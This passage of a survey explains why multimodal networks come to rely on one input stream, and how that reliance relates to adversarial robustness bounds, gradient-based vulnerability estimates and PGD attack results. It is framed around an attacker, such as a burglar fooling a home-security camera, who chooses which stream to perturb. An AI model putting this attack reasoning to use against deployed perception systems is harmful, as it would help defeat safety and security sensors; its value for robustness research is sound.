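*Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) divides theoretical explanations of dominance into those based on competition among streams during training and those based on statistical properties of the data. The distinction matters for predicting which stream will dominate, because an outsider may be able to estimate the properties of the data but cannot know the random starting weights the developer used.

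Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Modality Competition* that joint training can leave some streams unlearned in a simplified late-fusion network. Each encoder has one layer, with several randomly initialized units for each class. Each class has a characteristic pattern in each stream, and by chance one of the class's units in that stream's encoder starts slightly better aligned with the pattern than the others.

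Huang and colleagues show that, early in training, each step increases Γ, the alignment of the best unit, roughly in proportion to Γ^(q−1), where q is at least 3 and describes how sharply the units respond to weak inputs. With q = 3, a unit that is twice as well aligned improves four times as fast. Suppose the best audio unit starts at 0.011 and the best video unit at 0.010, with equally strong signals. When the audio unit reaches 1, the video unit has reached only about 0.1, so the audio unit's lead has grown from 10% to about tenfold.

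By then the network classifies many training examples of that class correctly, so the remaining error falls, and the video unit stays near its starting level until training has almost finished. The shared error thus adds to the effect of the faster growth.

Signal strength also matters. For q = 3, the network learns the stream with the larger product of starting alignment and signal strength, so a stream with twice the signal still loses if its best unit starts with less than half the alignment. Huang and colleagues prove that even when one stream has a much stronger signal, the network has a non-negligible probability of learning the weaker one. Their lower bound on this probability shrinks as the number of units per class grows, and it is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

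The theory also predicts that a jointly trained network can be less accurate than one trained on a single stream. In the simplified data, a stream sometimes contains too little information to identify the class. Suppose this happens in 1% of audio recordings and 5% of video recordings, and the joint network learns to use audio for 80% of classes and video for the rest. Its error rate will be about 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, compared with 1% for an audio-only network. This is another possible explanation for the kind of result Wang and colleagues found, without overfitting as the main cause.

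Because chance acts separately on each class, a network may learn to use sound for some classes and video for others. Huang and colleagues found signs of this in a network that classified products from images and text. When they tested its image encoder alone after joint training, accuracy was zero on some classes, including "fabric" and "business", that an image-only network could recognise. The encoder had not learned image features for those classes during joint training, but the experiment does not show whether the starting weights were the reason.

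In *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2023) study deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Such a network can compute only a weighted sum of its inputs, but as in nonlinear networks, each layer's updates during training depend on the weights in the other layers. Starting from small weights, a late-fusion network learns from one stream first and uses only that stream for a period, which they call the unimodal phase, before it learns from the other.

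The network first learns the stream that has the larger covariance with the target. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together, and it depends on their scale as well as their relationship. Write a for the size of the covariance between stream A and the target, and b for the smaller covariance of stream B. Let c be the covariance of B with whatever part of the target A has not already explained. For a two-layer late-fusion network with very small starting weights, the times at which the network learns the two streams have the ratio:

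t_B / t_A = 1 + (a − b) / c

Suppose the target equals x_A + 4x_B, where the inputs are independent with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The covariance with the target is 1 × 3² = 9 for A and 4 × 1² = 4 for B. The network therefore learns A first and takes 1 + 5/4 = 2.25 times as long to learn B. But B would be the better choice for a network that could use only one input, because it accounts for 16 units of the target's variance, compared with 9 for A.

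Rescaling the inputs can reverse the order in which the network learns the two streams. If a preprocessing step multiplied every value of x_B by 3, the standard deviation of x_B would match that of x_A, and its covariance with the target would rise to 12. The network would then learn B first, although the rescaling added no information to either stream. Developers usually normalise their inputs, which reduces this effect, but an outsider may not know how they did it.

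Overlap between the streams prolongs the unimodal phase because, once the network has learned A, less of the remaining error correlates with B. If A explained half of B's covariance with the target, c would be 2 instead of 4 and the time ratio would rise from 2.25 to 3.5.

The depth of fusion strongly affects this delay. When the streams meet in the first layer of a linear network, the network learns both at once, because weights that grow in response to one stream are immediately available to the other. With late fusion, each stream has its own stack of small weights, and growth in one stack doesn't help the other grow. Zhang, Latham and Saxe show that the unimodal phase lengthens as the streams meet later in the network.

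A long delay in learning B need not be permanent. With plenty of data, some error remains after the network has learned A, and this eventually leads it to learn B. If the network has too many weights for the amount of data, it can use A to memorise the training examples, including their noise, which leaves no error to drive the learning of B. Stopping training during the unimodal phase would also leave the network reliant on A.

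Early fusion does not always prevent a network from relying on one modality. Zhang, Latham and Saxe also describe a nonlinear task where early fusion fails. The task involves the exclusive-or rule, in which the answer depends on whether two inputs differ. Wang and colleagues found that moving fusion to a middle layer improved results on Kinetics only slightly.

Both theories fit the shared-error mechanism, but they differ on what determines which stream dominates. In the linear theory, it depends on the covariances, so repeated training on the same data should produce the same order. In the competition theory, a strong signal makes a stream more likely to dominate but doesn't guarantee it. The results of Wu and colleagues fall between the two. When the streams differed, the networks leaned in one direction, as a data-based theory predicts, but the small average gap on ModelNet40 suggests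 that chance can determine which stream dominates when the streams are similar in quality.

Both theories assume that training starts from small random weights, so they don't cover the many current systems built from encoders pretrained on other data. Huang and colleagues suggest that pretraining may help because it gives each encoder good features before joint training starts.

### A different diagnosis

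Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning*, point out that explanations based on imbalance leave something out. If a fast stream holds back a slow one, why does the fast stream also do worse than it would alone? They trained an audio network and a video network separately on three datasets, then compared their accuracy with that of the audio and video branches of a joint network:

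| Dataset | Audio alone | Audio branch in joint network | Video alone | Video branch in joint network | Fused prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, spoken emotions | 62.2% | 59.6% | 68.2% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Kinetics-Sounds, actions | 48.7% | 43.4% | 54.6% | 48.7% | 64.5% |
| VGGSound, audio events | 45.1% | 43.2% | 30.7% | 20.6% | 47.9% |

All six branches were worse than the corresponding single-stream networks. On CREMA-D, a dataset of short clips of actors expressing six emotions, the fused prediction was also less accurate than video alone.

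Wei, Luo and Luo blame a conflict between the encoders and the fusion module, which is meant to combine evidence from both streams. When video helps to identify the correct class, it reduces the gradient that reaches the audio encoder, and audio does the same to the video encoder. Restoring an encoder's full gradient would require the fusion module to ignore the other stream.

Their derivation compares the audio gradient in a joint network with the gradient in an audio-only network that has the same audio weights. The joint gradient is smaller whenever the video terms favour the correct class, but it can be larger on a clip where they favour a wrong class. The smaller gradient reflects the same reduction in remaining error as in the two-class example, where the audio encoder's error fell from 0.047 to 0.029. The shared-error mechanism therefore already predicts some loss in the dominant stream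 when the other stream is helpful.

The table gives some support to each account. On CREMA-D, the video branch was 31.5 points worse than the video-only network, while the audio branch was only 2.6 points worse than the audio-only one. The corresponding losses on VGGSound were 10.1 and 1.9 points. Greedy learning predicts such uneven losses. On Kinetics-Sounds, the losses were almost equal, at 5.9 points for video and 5.4 for audio, which fits a general conflict better than one stream suppressing the other.

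Wei, Luo and Luo tested their explanation by blocking parts of the gradient on CREMA-D. Ordinary joint training gave 65.1% accuracy. Preventing the fused loss from changing the encoders raised this to 73.3%, preventing the single-stream losses from changing the fusion module raised it to 74.2%, and doing both raised it to 77.5%. Part of the improvement may come from the single-stream losses themselves, since an encoder that receives no gradient from the fused loss needs another loss to learn from. Their implementation of Wang and colleagues' method, which adds such losses without blocking any gradients, reached 69.2%. The 8.3-point difference between this and 77.5% is better evidence that blocking matters, although the two methods also weight their losses differently.

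An experiment with duplicated streams could help distinguish the accounts. If a network receives the same images through both encoders, neither has an advantage in the data. Under greedy learning with strong early competition, one encoder should end up well trained and the other poorly trained, and which one is better should vary between runs. Under the conflict account, both should fall short of an encoder trained alone. Wu and colleagues ran the duplicated-stream part of this experiment, but they used utilization gaps to compare the branches with each other. Distinguishing the accounts would require comparing each branch with a single-stream network.

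Researchers could also leave the network unchanged and rescale each encoder's gradient on every example to undo the effect of the other stream. In the two-class example, this would multiply the video gradient by about thirteen. If the encoders then became as accurate as separately trained ones, the shared error would be enough to explain the lost accuracy. If they still fell short, something else would have to be the cause, such as the classifier weights learned from the fused loss.

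*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) offers one possible explanation. It attributes the loss of a stream to fusion-layer units that respond to features from more than one stream, together with neural networks' tendency to find simple solutions. The features of one stream can then become entangled with noise from another. This could happen even if every encoder received a gradient of the right size.

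### What an outsider can predict

An attacker who knows only the task might guess that the network relies on the stream that identifies the classes most clearly. For example, in *Balanced Multimodal Learning*, Huang and Wei expect the picture in a clip labelled "bus" to be easier to learn from than the sound, because the bus is easy to see while the sound includes many other street noises.

Anyone with similar data can make a more careful guess about which branch of the joint network will be stronger by measuring the accuracy of single-stream networks. In the experiments of Wei, Luo and Luo, this method gave the right answer on Kinetics-Sounds and VGGSound. It also worked on MOSI, a dataset of spoken opinions with audio, video and text, where text was the best stream both alone and in the joint network. It failed on CREMA-D, where video was 6 points better alone but the audio branch was 23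 points ahead in the joint network.

CREMA-D is a serious exception because it has some of the strongest dominance of any of the datasets. An attacker who ranked the streams by how informative they are would choose the wrong one where the choice seemed most likely to matter. The greedy learner hypothesis would explain the result if audio is faster to learn, but the final accuracies do not show learning speed. Someone trying to predict the dominant stream should therefore compare how quickly single-stream networks improve early in training, as well as their final accuracy.

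Some tasks have no strongly dominant stream. Vo and colleagues classify CREMA-D as highly imbalanced towards audio, and the sentiment datasets MOSI and CH-SIMS as highly imbalanced towards text. They rate imbalance as low in two audio-visual datasets, AVE and Kinetics-Sounds, and two image-text datasets, Twitter15 and Sarcasm. The sample is small, and *MOSAIC* (2026) notes that researchers test balancing methods largely on audio-visual benchmarks. Still, these ratings give an outsider reason to doubt that every multimodal network has an obvious dominant stream.

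The type of network can indicate which stream dominates better than the task can. Huang and Wei argue that text naturally becomes dominant when developers build a multimodal model on top of a large language model. The language model has learned extensively from text before it receives any images or sound. An outsider who recognises this design can reasonably guess that text dominates without knowing the training data, but the guess applies to the model as a whole and may be wrong for questions that only an image can answer.

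An attacker with suitable data can train a substitute network and measure how much it relies on each modality. A single substitute is weak evidence about the target if the outcome varies between runs. Suppose joint training on a task produces an audio-dominant network in 90% of runs, and the target is another run of the same procedure. A single substitute will have the same dominant stream as the target 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If only 60% of runs are audio-dominant, the figure is 52%, little better than chance.

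Training many substitutes and choosing the most frequent dominant stream would raise the success rates to about 90% and 60%. More substitutes cannot raise the rates further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the target's own random start. The attacker can also use the substitutes to judge how much confidence the guess deserves. If the dominant stream varies from one substitute to the next, the data do not determine it.

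The target will rarely have been trained by exactly the same procedure as the attacker's substitutes. Its developer may have used a different learning rate, a stronger penalty on the weights, pretrained encoders or a later point of fusion. The experiments and theories above suggest that each of these choices affects the degree of reliance, and some could change which stream dominates. An attacker who knows the architecture can copy part of the procedure, and benefits from varying the unknown settings across the substitutes. If audio dominates in all of them, it is much safer to conclude that it also dominates in the target than if it dominates in only one.

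Knowing which modality the network relies on overall may not be enough, because its reliance may differ between classes. If the theory of Huang and colleagues holds for the home-security camera, its network might have learned to recognize screams and barking mainly by sound and breaking glass mainly from the picture. It would then appear to rely mainly on audio on an average test set. The burglar, who cares only about breaking glass, would need to measure the substitutes' reliance on clips of breaking glass.

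## Why the most relied-on stream need not be the most vulnerable

An attacker who identifies the dominant stream does not yet know whether small changes to it do the most harm, because a stream can supply most of the margin even if its contribution changes only slowly with its input. Yang and colleagues separate the size of a stream's contribution from its rate of change in a lower bound on the size of the perturbation that an attacker needs.

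Their bound extends an older approach for networks with a single input. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) combined a network's margin with a limit on how fast its scores can change. If the correct class leads by 2.7, and a perturbation can reduce that lead by at most 3 per unit of length, then an attacker needs a perturbation of length at least 0.9. With two streams there are two rates of change, and the fusion layer determines how much each one matters.

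### Margin, fusion weight and sensitivity

Take a clip that the network correctly assigns to class y, and a rival class j. The fused margin M is the difference between their scores. In a late-fusion network, Yang and colleagues write it as:

M = c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β

Each stream contributes the product of its fusion weight c and its own margin ζ. The last term, β, is the difference between the two classes' constants, and no perturbation can change it.

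To find c for the audio stream, subtract the row of audio weights for scream from the row for breaking glass, and take the length of the resulting list. To find ζ, multiply the audio features by the same list and divide by c:

cₐ = ‖Wₐ,y − Wₐ,j‖₂

ζₐ = (Wₐ,y − Wₐ,j) · φₐ(xₐ) / cₐ

ζ is the signed distance from the clip's audio features to the boundary where the audio terms for the two classes are equal. It is negative if the audio terms score the wrong class higher. In the camera example, the audio terms score breaking glass 3.0 higher than scream. That gap could come from a weight of 2 and a margin of 1.5, or a weight of 1 and a margin of 3.

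The fusion weight alone doesn't measure reliance. If a developer doubled every audio feature and halved every audio weight, the network would give the same scores. The weight c would halve and the margin ζ would double, but their product would still be 3.0.

The sensitivity τ limits how far a stream's margin can move when its input changes. It is the smallest number for which this always holds:

|ζ(x) − ζ(x′)| ≤ τ ‖x − x′‖₂

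τ is a Lipschitz constant, so if it is 0.5, a perturbation of length 1 can move the stream's margin by at most 0.5. Yang and colleagues call the product cτ the stream's vulnerability indicator. Doubling the features and halving the weights would double τ and halve c, so the indicator would stay the same.

### The bound and its proof

The bound on the robustness radius P, the smallest perturbation across both streams that produces a tie, is:

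P ≥ M / √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²)

The main part of the proof takes three steps. Write d₁ and d₂ for the lengths of the perturbations to the two streams.

1. At a tie, the fused margin is zero, so the perturbation has removed all of M. The constant β cancels, and M equals c₁ times the fall in ζ₁ plus c₂ times the fall in ζ₂.
2. Neither margin can fall by more than its sensitivity times the length of the perturbation to that stream. Therefore M ≤ c₁τ₁d₁ + c₂τ₂d₂.
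3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²) × √(d₁² + d₂²). The last factor is the length of the whole perturbation, so dividing by the other factor gives the bound.

For a single-stream attack on stream 1, d₂ is zero and step 2 is enough:

d₁ ≥ M / (c₁τ₁)

The bound for stream 2 has c₂τ₂ in place of c₁τ₁. The numerator is the same because the attacker must remove the whole lead whichever stream they alter, so the stream with the larger cτ has the weaker guarantee. A stream's margin helps protect the network equally against attacks on either stream.

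An attacker who can alter both streams might choose d₁ and d₂ in proportion to c₁τ₁ and c₂τ₂, because the inequality in Step 3 is tightest there. If one indicator is much larger than the other, nearly all the perturbation belongs in its stream, and altering the other stream as well gains little.

Both c and τ depend on the rival class, so a guarantee against every wrong answer needs a separate calculation for each rival. The runner-up may not be the easiest class to reach. On the camera clip, scream trails breaking glass by 2.7 and barking dog by 3.9. If the audio indicator were 2 for scream and 3 for barking dog, the bound for an audio attack would be 1.35 for scream and 1.30 for barking dog. Which stream is weaker can also vary with the rival, so a burglar who wants a false report of barking might attack a different stream from one who wants a false report of a scream.

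### Preference for a sensitive stream

In the analysis of Yang and colleagues, preference for one stream affects the bound partly through M. Training neglects the other stream, so its margin stays small and M is lower than it could be. This makes the network easier to attack through either stream by the same factor, so it does not favour one target over the other.

They also argue that the preferred stream receives a larger fusion weight, which amplifies any change in its margin. If that stream is also sensitive, its cτ becomes much larger than the other stream's, and it becomes the natural target. But the argument depends on the preferred stream being sensitive. Joint training favours streams that separate the classes well, and the ordinary loss does not directly penalise a margin that changes steeply with the input, so a network can come to prefer either a sensitive or an insensitive stream.

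When both streams favour the correct class, the two indicators have the ratio:

(c₁τ₁) / (c₂τ₂) = (c₁ζ₁ / c₂ζ₂) × (τ₁/ζ₁) / (τ₂/ζ₂)

The first factor on the right compares the streams' contributions to the fused margin, and the rest compares their sensitivity per unit of margin. If the streams have similar sensitivity per unit of margin, the one that contributes more, which is the one the network relies on more, is also more vulnerable by this measure. If stream 1 contributes six times as much as stream 2, stream 2 is more vulnerable only when its sensitivity per unit of margin is more than six times that of stream 1.

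An encoder that joint training has left undertrained might barely respond to its input, which would make it a poor target. Or it might respond strongly to irrelevant details, which would give it a small margin and high sensitivity. It isn't obvious which is more common.

On Kinetics-Sounds, the preferred modality is also the more sensitive one. Yang and colleagues found that the jointly trained network preferred audio and that audio had the higher vulnerability indicators. On the same dataset, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SAGG*, estimated the encoder sensitivities of a jointly trained network as 8.74 for audio and 6.31 for video. These estimates leave out the classifier weights, so they correspond to τ rather than cτ. The results fit Yang and colleagues' explanation, but they cannot show whether preference would have made audio more vulnerable without its higher sensitivity.

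Some definitions of a dominant stream leave out sensitivity. In *Multimodal Negative Learning*, Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025) derive a similar bound for networks that take a weighted average of two separate predictions. They call a stream the "robust dominant modality" if it has more confidence in the correct class and a larger margin. During training, that stream guides the other in ruling out wrong classes. Because their bound also has sensitivity in the denominator, a "robust dominant" stream could be the easier one to attack.

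Gong and colleagues also conclude that larger margins make the network more robust, which holds if the sensitivities stay the same. Doubling every score in both streams would double both the margins and the sensitivities, and the bound would not change.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real network. The constant β is zero.

| | Fusion weight c | Sensitivity τ | Stream's own margin ζ | Contribution cζ | Indicator cτ |
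|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Stream 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Stream 1 is dominant in that it supplies 3.0 of the fused margin of 3.5. Stream 2 would still get this sample right without stream 1, but only by 0.5. An attacker who alters only stream 1 needs a perturbation of at least 3.5 / 1.0 = 3.5, while one who alters only stream 2 needs at least 3.5 / 3.0 ≈ 1.17, so the minor stream has the weaker guarantee.

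For an attacker who can alter both streams, the bound is 3.5 / √(1² + 3²) = 1.11. This is only slightly below 1.17, so access to the dominant stream adds very little.

Now suppose the developer makes the network rely more evenly on the two streams by setting both fusion weights to 1.5. The fused margin becomes 1.5 × 1.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 3.0, and stream 1's share falls from 86% to 75%. The indicators become 0.75 and 4.5, which gives bounds of 4.0 for stream 1 and 0.67 for stream 2. Because the change moved weight onto the more sensitive stream, it strengthened stream 1's guarantee, which was already strong, and weakened stream 2's.

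Swapping the two sensitivities reverses the ranking:

| Sensitivities (τ₁, τ₂) | Fusion weights (c₁, c₂) | Fused margin | Bound for stream 1 | Bound for stream 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 3 | 2, 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.17 |
| 0.5, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| 3, 0.5 | 2, 1 | 3.5 | 0.58 | 7.0 |
| 3, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 4.0 |

With the sensitivities swapped, the dominant stream is the better target both before and after the reweighting. The swap does not change how much each stream contributes to the margin, so an attacker who knew only the contributions could not tell which case they were facing.

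These figures are lower bounds, but in one simple case they are also the true distances. If each stream's margin is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the input values have no limits, the margin falls at the full rate τ when the attacker moves in the steepest direction. A perturbation of 1.17 in stream 2 would then produce a tie, while stream 1 would need a perturbation of at least 3.5. A network's less important stream can therefore be the more vulnerable one, though the example does not show how often this happens.

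The reweighting is also artificial because it changes only the fusion weights, while a real balancing method changes the encoders too. When Zhang and Zhang trained a network with one form of gradient modulation, their sensitivity estimates fell to 6.52 for audio and 5.18 for video.

### Streams that cannot move far enough

The sensitivity τ limits how steeply a stream's margin can change, but an attacker also needs the margin to move far enough. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, and a poorly trained encoder may produce nearly the same features for any picture. In such a stream, there may be no input that overcomes a strong lead from the other stream.

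In the original example, stream 1 contributes 3.0. To cancel this, stream 2's margin has to fall from 0.5 to −3, because its fusion weight is 1. After the reweighting, stream 1 contributes 2.25 and stream 2's weight is 1.5, so stream 2's margin has to fall only to −2.25 / 1.5 = −1.5.

Suppose that no valid input can push stream 2's margin below −2. Before the reweighting, no perturbation of stream 2 alone, however large, can produce the wrong answer. Stream 2's bound of 1.17 is still correct, but an attacker has to perturb stream 1, even though its guarantee is three times as strong. The reweighting makes reliance more even, but it also brings the required margin for stream 2 to −1.5, which is within reach. An attack on stream 2 alone may then need a perturbation as short as 0.67.

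A stream that normally supplies most of the margin must be able to move the fused scores a long way, at least toward the correct class, while a neglected stream may not be able to. This is a better reason to attack the dominant stream than the size of its fusion weight. The missing-stream and shuffling tests partly indicate how far a stream can move the scores, because they show what happens when its contribution changes completely.

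### Estimating vulnerability from gradients

τ is difficult to calculate, but an attacker with the network's weights can easily measure how steep the loss is at a particular input. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that the worst small perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about ε times the length of the gradient. This is a first-order estimate because it assumes the slope stays constant over the whole distance ε.

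Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, apply this idea to each stream of a multimodal network. They perturb the encoded features rather than the raw input, and they set each stream's budget to a fixed fraction λ of the length of its features. The estimated rise in the loss is then:

λ × (length of the gradient) × (length of the features)

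Since λ is the same for all streams, we can rank their vulnerability by the product of gradient length and feature length. Suppose the audio gradient has length 0.2 and the features have length 10, while the video gradient has length 0.5 and the features have length 2. With λ = 0.1, the budgets are 1.0 for audio and 0.2 for video, and the estimated rises in the loss are 0.2 and 0.1. Audio is more vulnerable even though its gradient is smaller, because the rule gives it a larger budget.

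The link to cτ is easiest to see with two classes and perturbations to the raw input. As the account of joint training showed, both streams share the same remaining error, 1 / (1 + exp(M)). The gradient of the loss with respect to one stream's input has the length:

remaining error × c × s

Here s is the steepest slope of the stream's margin at that input. With equal budgets, the gradients rank the streams by c × s. Because s is at most τ, c × s is a local version of the vulnerability indicator. With more than two classes, the match is only approximate because the gradient combines several rival classes.

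Perturbing the features instead of the raw input changes what the estimate measures. In the late-fusion network of Yang and colleagues, the features go straight into the linear classifier, so the gradient with respect to them has length c times the remaining error and does not depend on the encoder's sensitivity. Multiplying by the length of the features gives the shared error times c‖φ‖, and c‖φ‖ is the most the stream could contribute to the fused margin with features of that length. The estimate would therefore reflect reliance more than how easily an attacker could exploit the raw input.

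The model that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested processes the encoded features further before making a prediction, so their gradients capture some of the network's sensitivity but leave out every step before the features. The researchers also warn that feature length may be related to vulnerability in a trained network but is a poor quantity to minimise during training. One network that they trained to reduce the product of the two lengths classified 72.8% of samples correctly under attacks on its features, but only 2.8% under attacks on its inputs.

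A first-order estimate doesn't guarantee anything, because the loss may become much steeper or flatter a short distance from the input. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched the damage from real attacks in their experiments. The estimate also describes the specific input being attacked, whereas τ describes the steepest slope the network can produce.

### Guarantees are not measured distances

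A lower bound of 1.17 means that no perturbation shorter than 1.17 can succeed. The shortest successful perturbation might have a length of 1.2 or 12. A stream with a small bound is therefore not necessarily easy to attack, and ranking streams by their bounds can give a different order than ranking them by their shortest successful perturbations.

Finding either quantity exactly is impractical for large networks. *LiST* (2026) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant or its true robust radius is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit as typically far too pessimistic. The paper also excludes attention layers, the main component of transformers, from its statement that networks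 built from standard layers have such a constant at all.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compared the product of the layer constants with estimates of how steep networks were near particular inputs. For ResNet-110, an image network with 110 layers, the product was so much larger than the estimates that it was useless in practice.

This looseness can differ between streams. τ might overstate the sensitivity of a deep video encoder far more than that of a shallow audio encoder. Suppose that stream 2's sensitivity of 3 in the worked example comes from multiplying layer constants, but its margin never changes faster than 0.6 per unit over a wide enough region around the sample. An attacker would then need a perturbation of at least 3.5 / 0.6 = 5.83 in stream 2, so stream 1, with a bound of 3.5, could be the better target.

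Zhang and Zhang estimate each encoder's slopes on validation clips instead of multiplying layer constants. These estimates could be too low, rather than too high, because an encoder may be steeper at untested inputs. The radii calculated from them are therefore not strict guarantees.

The main theorem also holds only for late fusion. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues extend the bound to earlier fusion by giving each margin a sensitivity to each input. The indicator for stream 1 becomes:

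c₁τ₁₁ + c₂τ₂₁

The new term, τ₂₁, is the sensitivity of stream 2's margin to stream 1's input. In the worked example, stream 1 had an indicator of 1.0. If its input could also move stream 2's margin at a rate of 2.5, its indicator would rise to 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2.5 = 3.5. Stream 2's indicator would remain 3.0, assuming its input did not move stream 1's margin. Stream 1, the dominant stream, would then have the weaker guarantee because its input also influences stream 2's features.

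### Comparing budgets between streams

Comparing the bounds also requires a common scale for perturbations, because sensitivity is a change in margin per unit of input and so depends on the unit. Suppose stream 2 in the worked example consists of LiDAR coordinates in metres. Its indicator is 3 per metre and its bound is 1.17 metres. In centimetres, the indicator becomes 0.03 and the bound 117. Stream 1's bound is 3.5, so switching from metres to centimetres would make stream 2 look like the harder target instead of the easier one.

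The same problem affects spectrograms and pixels, though it is harder to notice. The sensitivity estimates on Kinetics-Sounds, 8.74 and 6.31, are close enough that scaling the inputs differently could reverse their order.

Researchers who attack both sound and pictures have to decide how large a change to allow in each, and the ratios they choose vary widely. In *Push-Pull*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) attacked a network that detects who is speaking in a video. They noted that the numerical size of an imperceptible change differs greatly between the two streams, and set the audio limit to one thousandth of the visual limit. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019) used limits of 256 to 1,024 for audio and 4 to 16 for video, so the audio limit was 64 times as large. Most of this difference probably comes from the way each group stored its data. Still, Chen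 and colleagues' finding that visual attacks did more damage than audio attacks depends on the ratio they chose.

Five volunteers compared 12 pairs of original and altered clips to test whether people could notice the perturbations. They identified the matching clip 53% of the time, close to guessing. The altered clips contained changes to both streams, so the test suggests that both changes were hard to notice but doesn't show that they were equally far below the level at which people would notice them. If the audio budget could have been ten times larger without anyone hearing the difference, the comparison was unfair to audio attacks.

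The number of entries in each stream also matters. The spectrogram in the camera example has 25,600 entries, while a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. An l2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change every spectrogram entry by 0.0031 but every pixel value by only 0.0013. To keep the change per entry equal, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues would scale the l2 budget with the square root of the number of entries, which would make the picture's budget about 2.4 times the spectrogram's.

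The choice of attack budget can decide which stream appears more vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues consider a single unit connected to every input, with starting weights of the usual size. The length of its gradient hardly depends on the number of inputs. Two streams with such units would therefore be about equally vulnerable under equal l2 budgets, but if every entry in both streams could change by the same amount, the picture would be 2.4 times as vulnerable as the other stream. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a similar dependence on input size in trained networks, although strong regularization weakened it.

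Setting the budget to a fraction of the input's length, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do with features, removes the dependence on units, because a 1% change is the same in metres and centimetres. But the length of an input can depend on an arbitrary zero point. LiDAR points 50 metres from the sensor would get ten times the budget of points 5 metres away, even if moving them by 10 centimetres were equally difficult. A 1% change to a picture may also be much easier to notice than a 1% change to a sound, or the reverse.

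Text is even harder to compare, because there is no obvious unit in which replacing one word with another is a small change. For this reason, Yang and colleagues ran gradient attacks only on the images when they tested a network that uses images and text.

It is more useful to compare how much a particular attacker could remove from the fused margin through each stream. Let ε be the largest perturbation that the attacker can make in a stream without detection, in whatever unit suits that stream. The attacker can then remove at most ε × c × τ from the margin, which is in the same units as the scores for every stream. In the original worked example, suppose the attacker can hide a perturbation of 4 in stream 1 but only 0.5 in stream 2. The attacker can then remove at most 4.0 through stream 1 and 1.5 through stream 2. Because the margin is 3.5, an attack on stream 2 alone is certain to fail,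 while an attack on stream 1 alone might succeed, even though stream 2's vulnerability indicator is three times as large.

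## Attack experiments on audio, video, text and images

To test whether reliance predicts vulnerability, researchers need to measure, on the same network, how much accuracy is lost without each stream and how much damage a comparable attack does in each stream. They usually make only one of these measurements, so the other has to come from separately trained networks or from different models that use the same data.

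### Shifting the budget to the more vulnerable streams

*High-Modality Multimodal Transformer* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) introduced HighMMT, a single network that handles up to ten modalities. A shared encoder processes each modality separately. Cross-attention between each pair of modalities then lets the features of one draw on those of the other, and a classifier uses all the results.

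Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used PGD to attack HighMMT's encoded features, one modality at a time, with the same relative perturbation budget for each. On CMU-MOSEI, a dataset of about 23,000 English video clips labelled for sentiment, the damage differed widely between video, audio and text, and video was the most vulnerable.

They then used these differences to strengthen attacks on all streams at once. An ordinary attack gives every stream an equal part of the budget, while theirs gives more to streams with a high first-order estimate of vulnerability. Write s for a stream's share of the total estimated vulnerability. The fraction of the budget that stream m receives is:

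w_m = exp(s_m / T) / Σ_k exp(s_k / T)

The temperature T controls how unequal the fractions are. As T approaches zero, the whole budget goes to the most vulnerable stream, and at very high values the split becomes equal. The tests used T = 0.5.

Suppose video accounts for 60% of the estimated vulnerability, text for 25% and audio for 15%. At a temperature of T = 0.5, they receive 53%, 26% and 21% of the budget. By the first-order estimate, this raises the loss by 24% more than an equal split would, while putting everything into video would raise it by 80% more. Even a modality that accounted for all the vulnerability would receive only 79% of the budget, so the tests measure the effect of fairly mild targeting.

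The table shows PGD results on CMU-MOSEI for an undefended network and four networks trained with fast adversarial training, which saves time by computing each training perturbation in a single gradient step. The last two columns include only samples that the network classified correctly both before and after the attack.

| Network | Attack strength λ | Correct without attack | Equal split | Shifted budget |
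|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.2 | 77.92% | 22.87% | 21.69% |
| Undefended | 0.5 | 77.92% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 0.5 | 78.83% | 55.76% | 55.12% |
| FGSM-EP | 0.5 | 79.09% | 63.77% | 58.86% |
| FGSM-MEP | 0.5 | 78.70% | 63.79% | 58.65% |
| FGSM-PCO | 0.5 | 79.26% | 61.73% | 53.63% |

Targeting one modality did little extra damage to the undefended network. At strength 0.2, splitting the attack budget equally across modalities already lowered performance by 55 percentage points, and shifting the budget lowered it by about one more. At strength 0.5, the equal split did so much damage that shifting the budget could not add to it.

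Aiming the attack added more damage against some of the adversarially trained networks. The FGSM-PCO network lost 25.6 points instead of 17.5. But the FGSM-RS network lost only 0.6 points more, so adversarial training does not always leave a weak stream for the attacker to find. On UR-FUNNY, a humour-recognition task, shifting the budget at strength 0.5 made the adversarially trained networks lose between 1.7 and 5.4 additional points.

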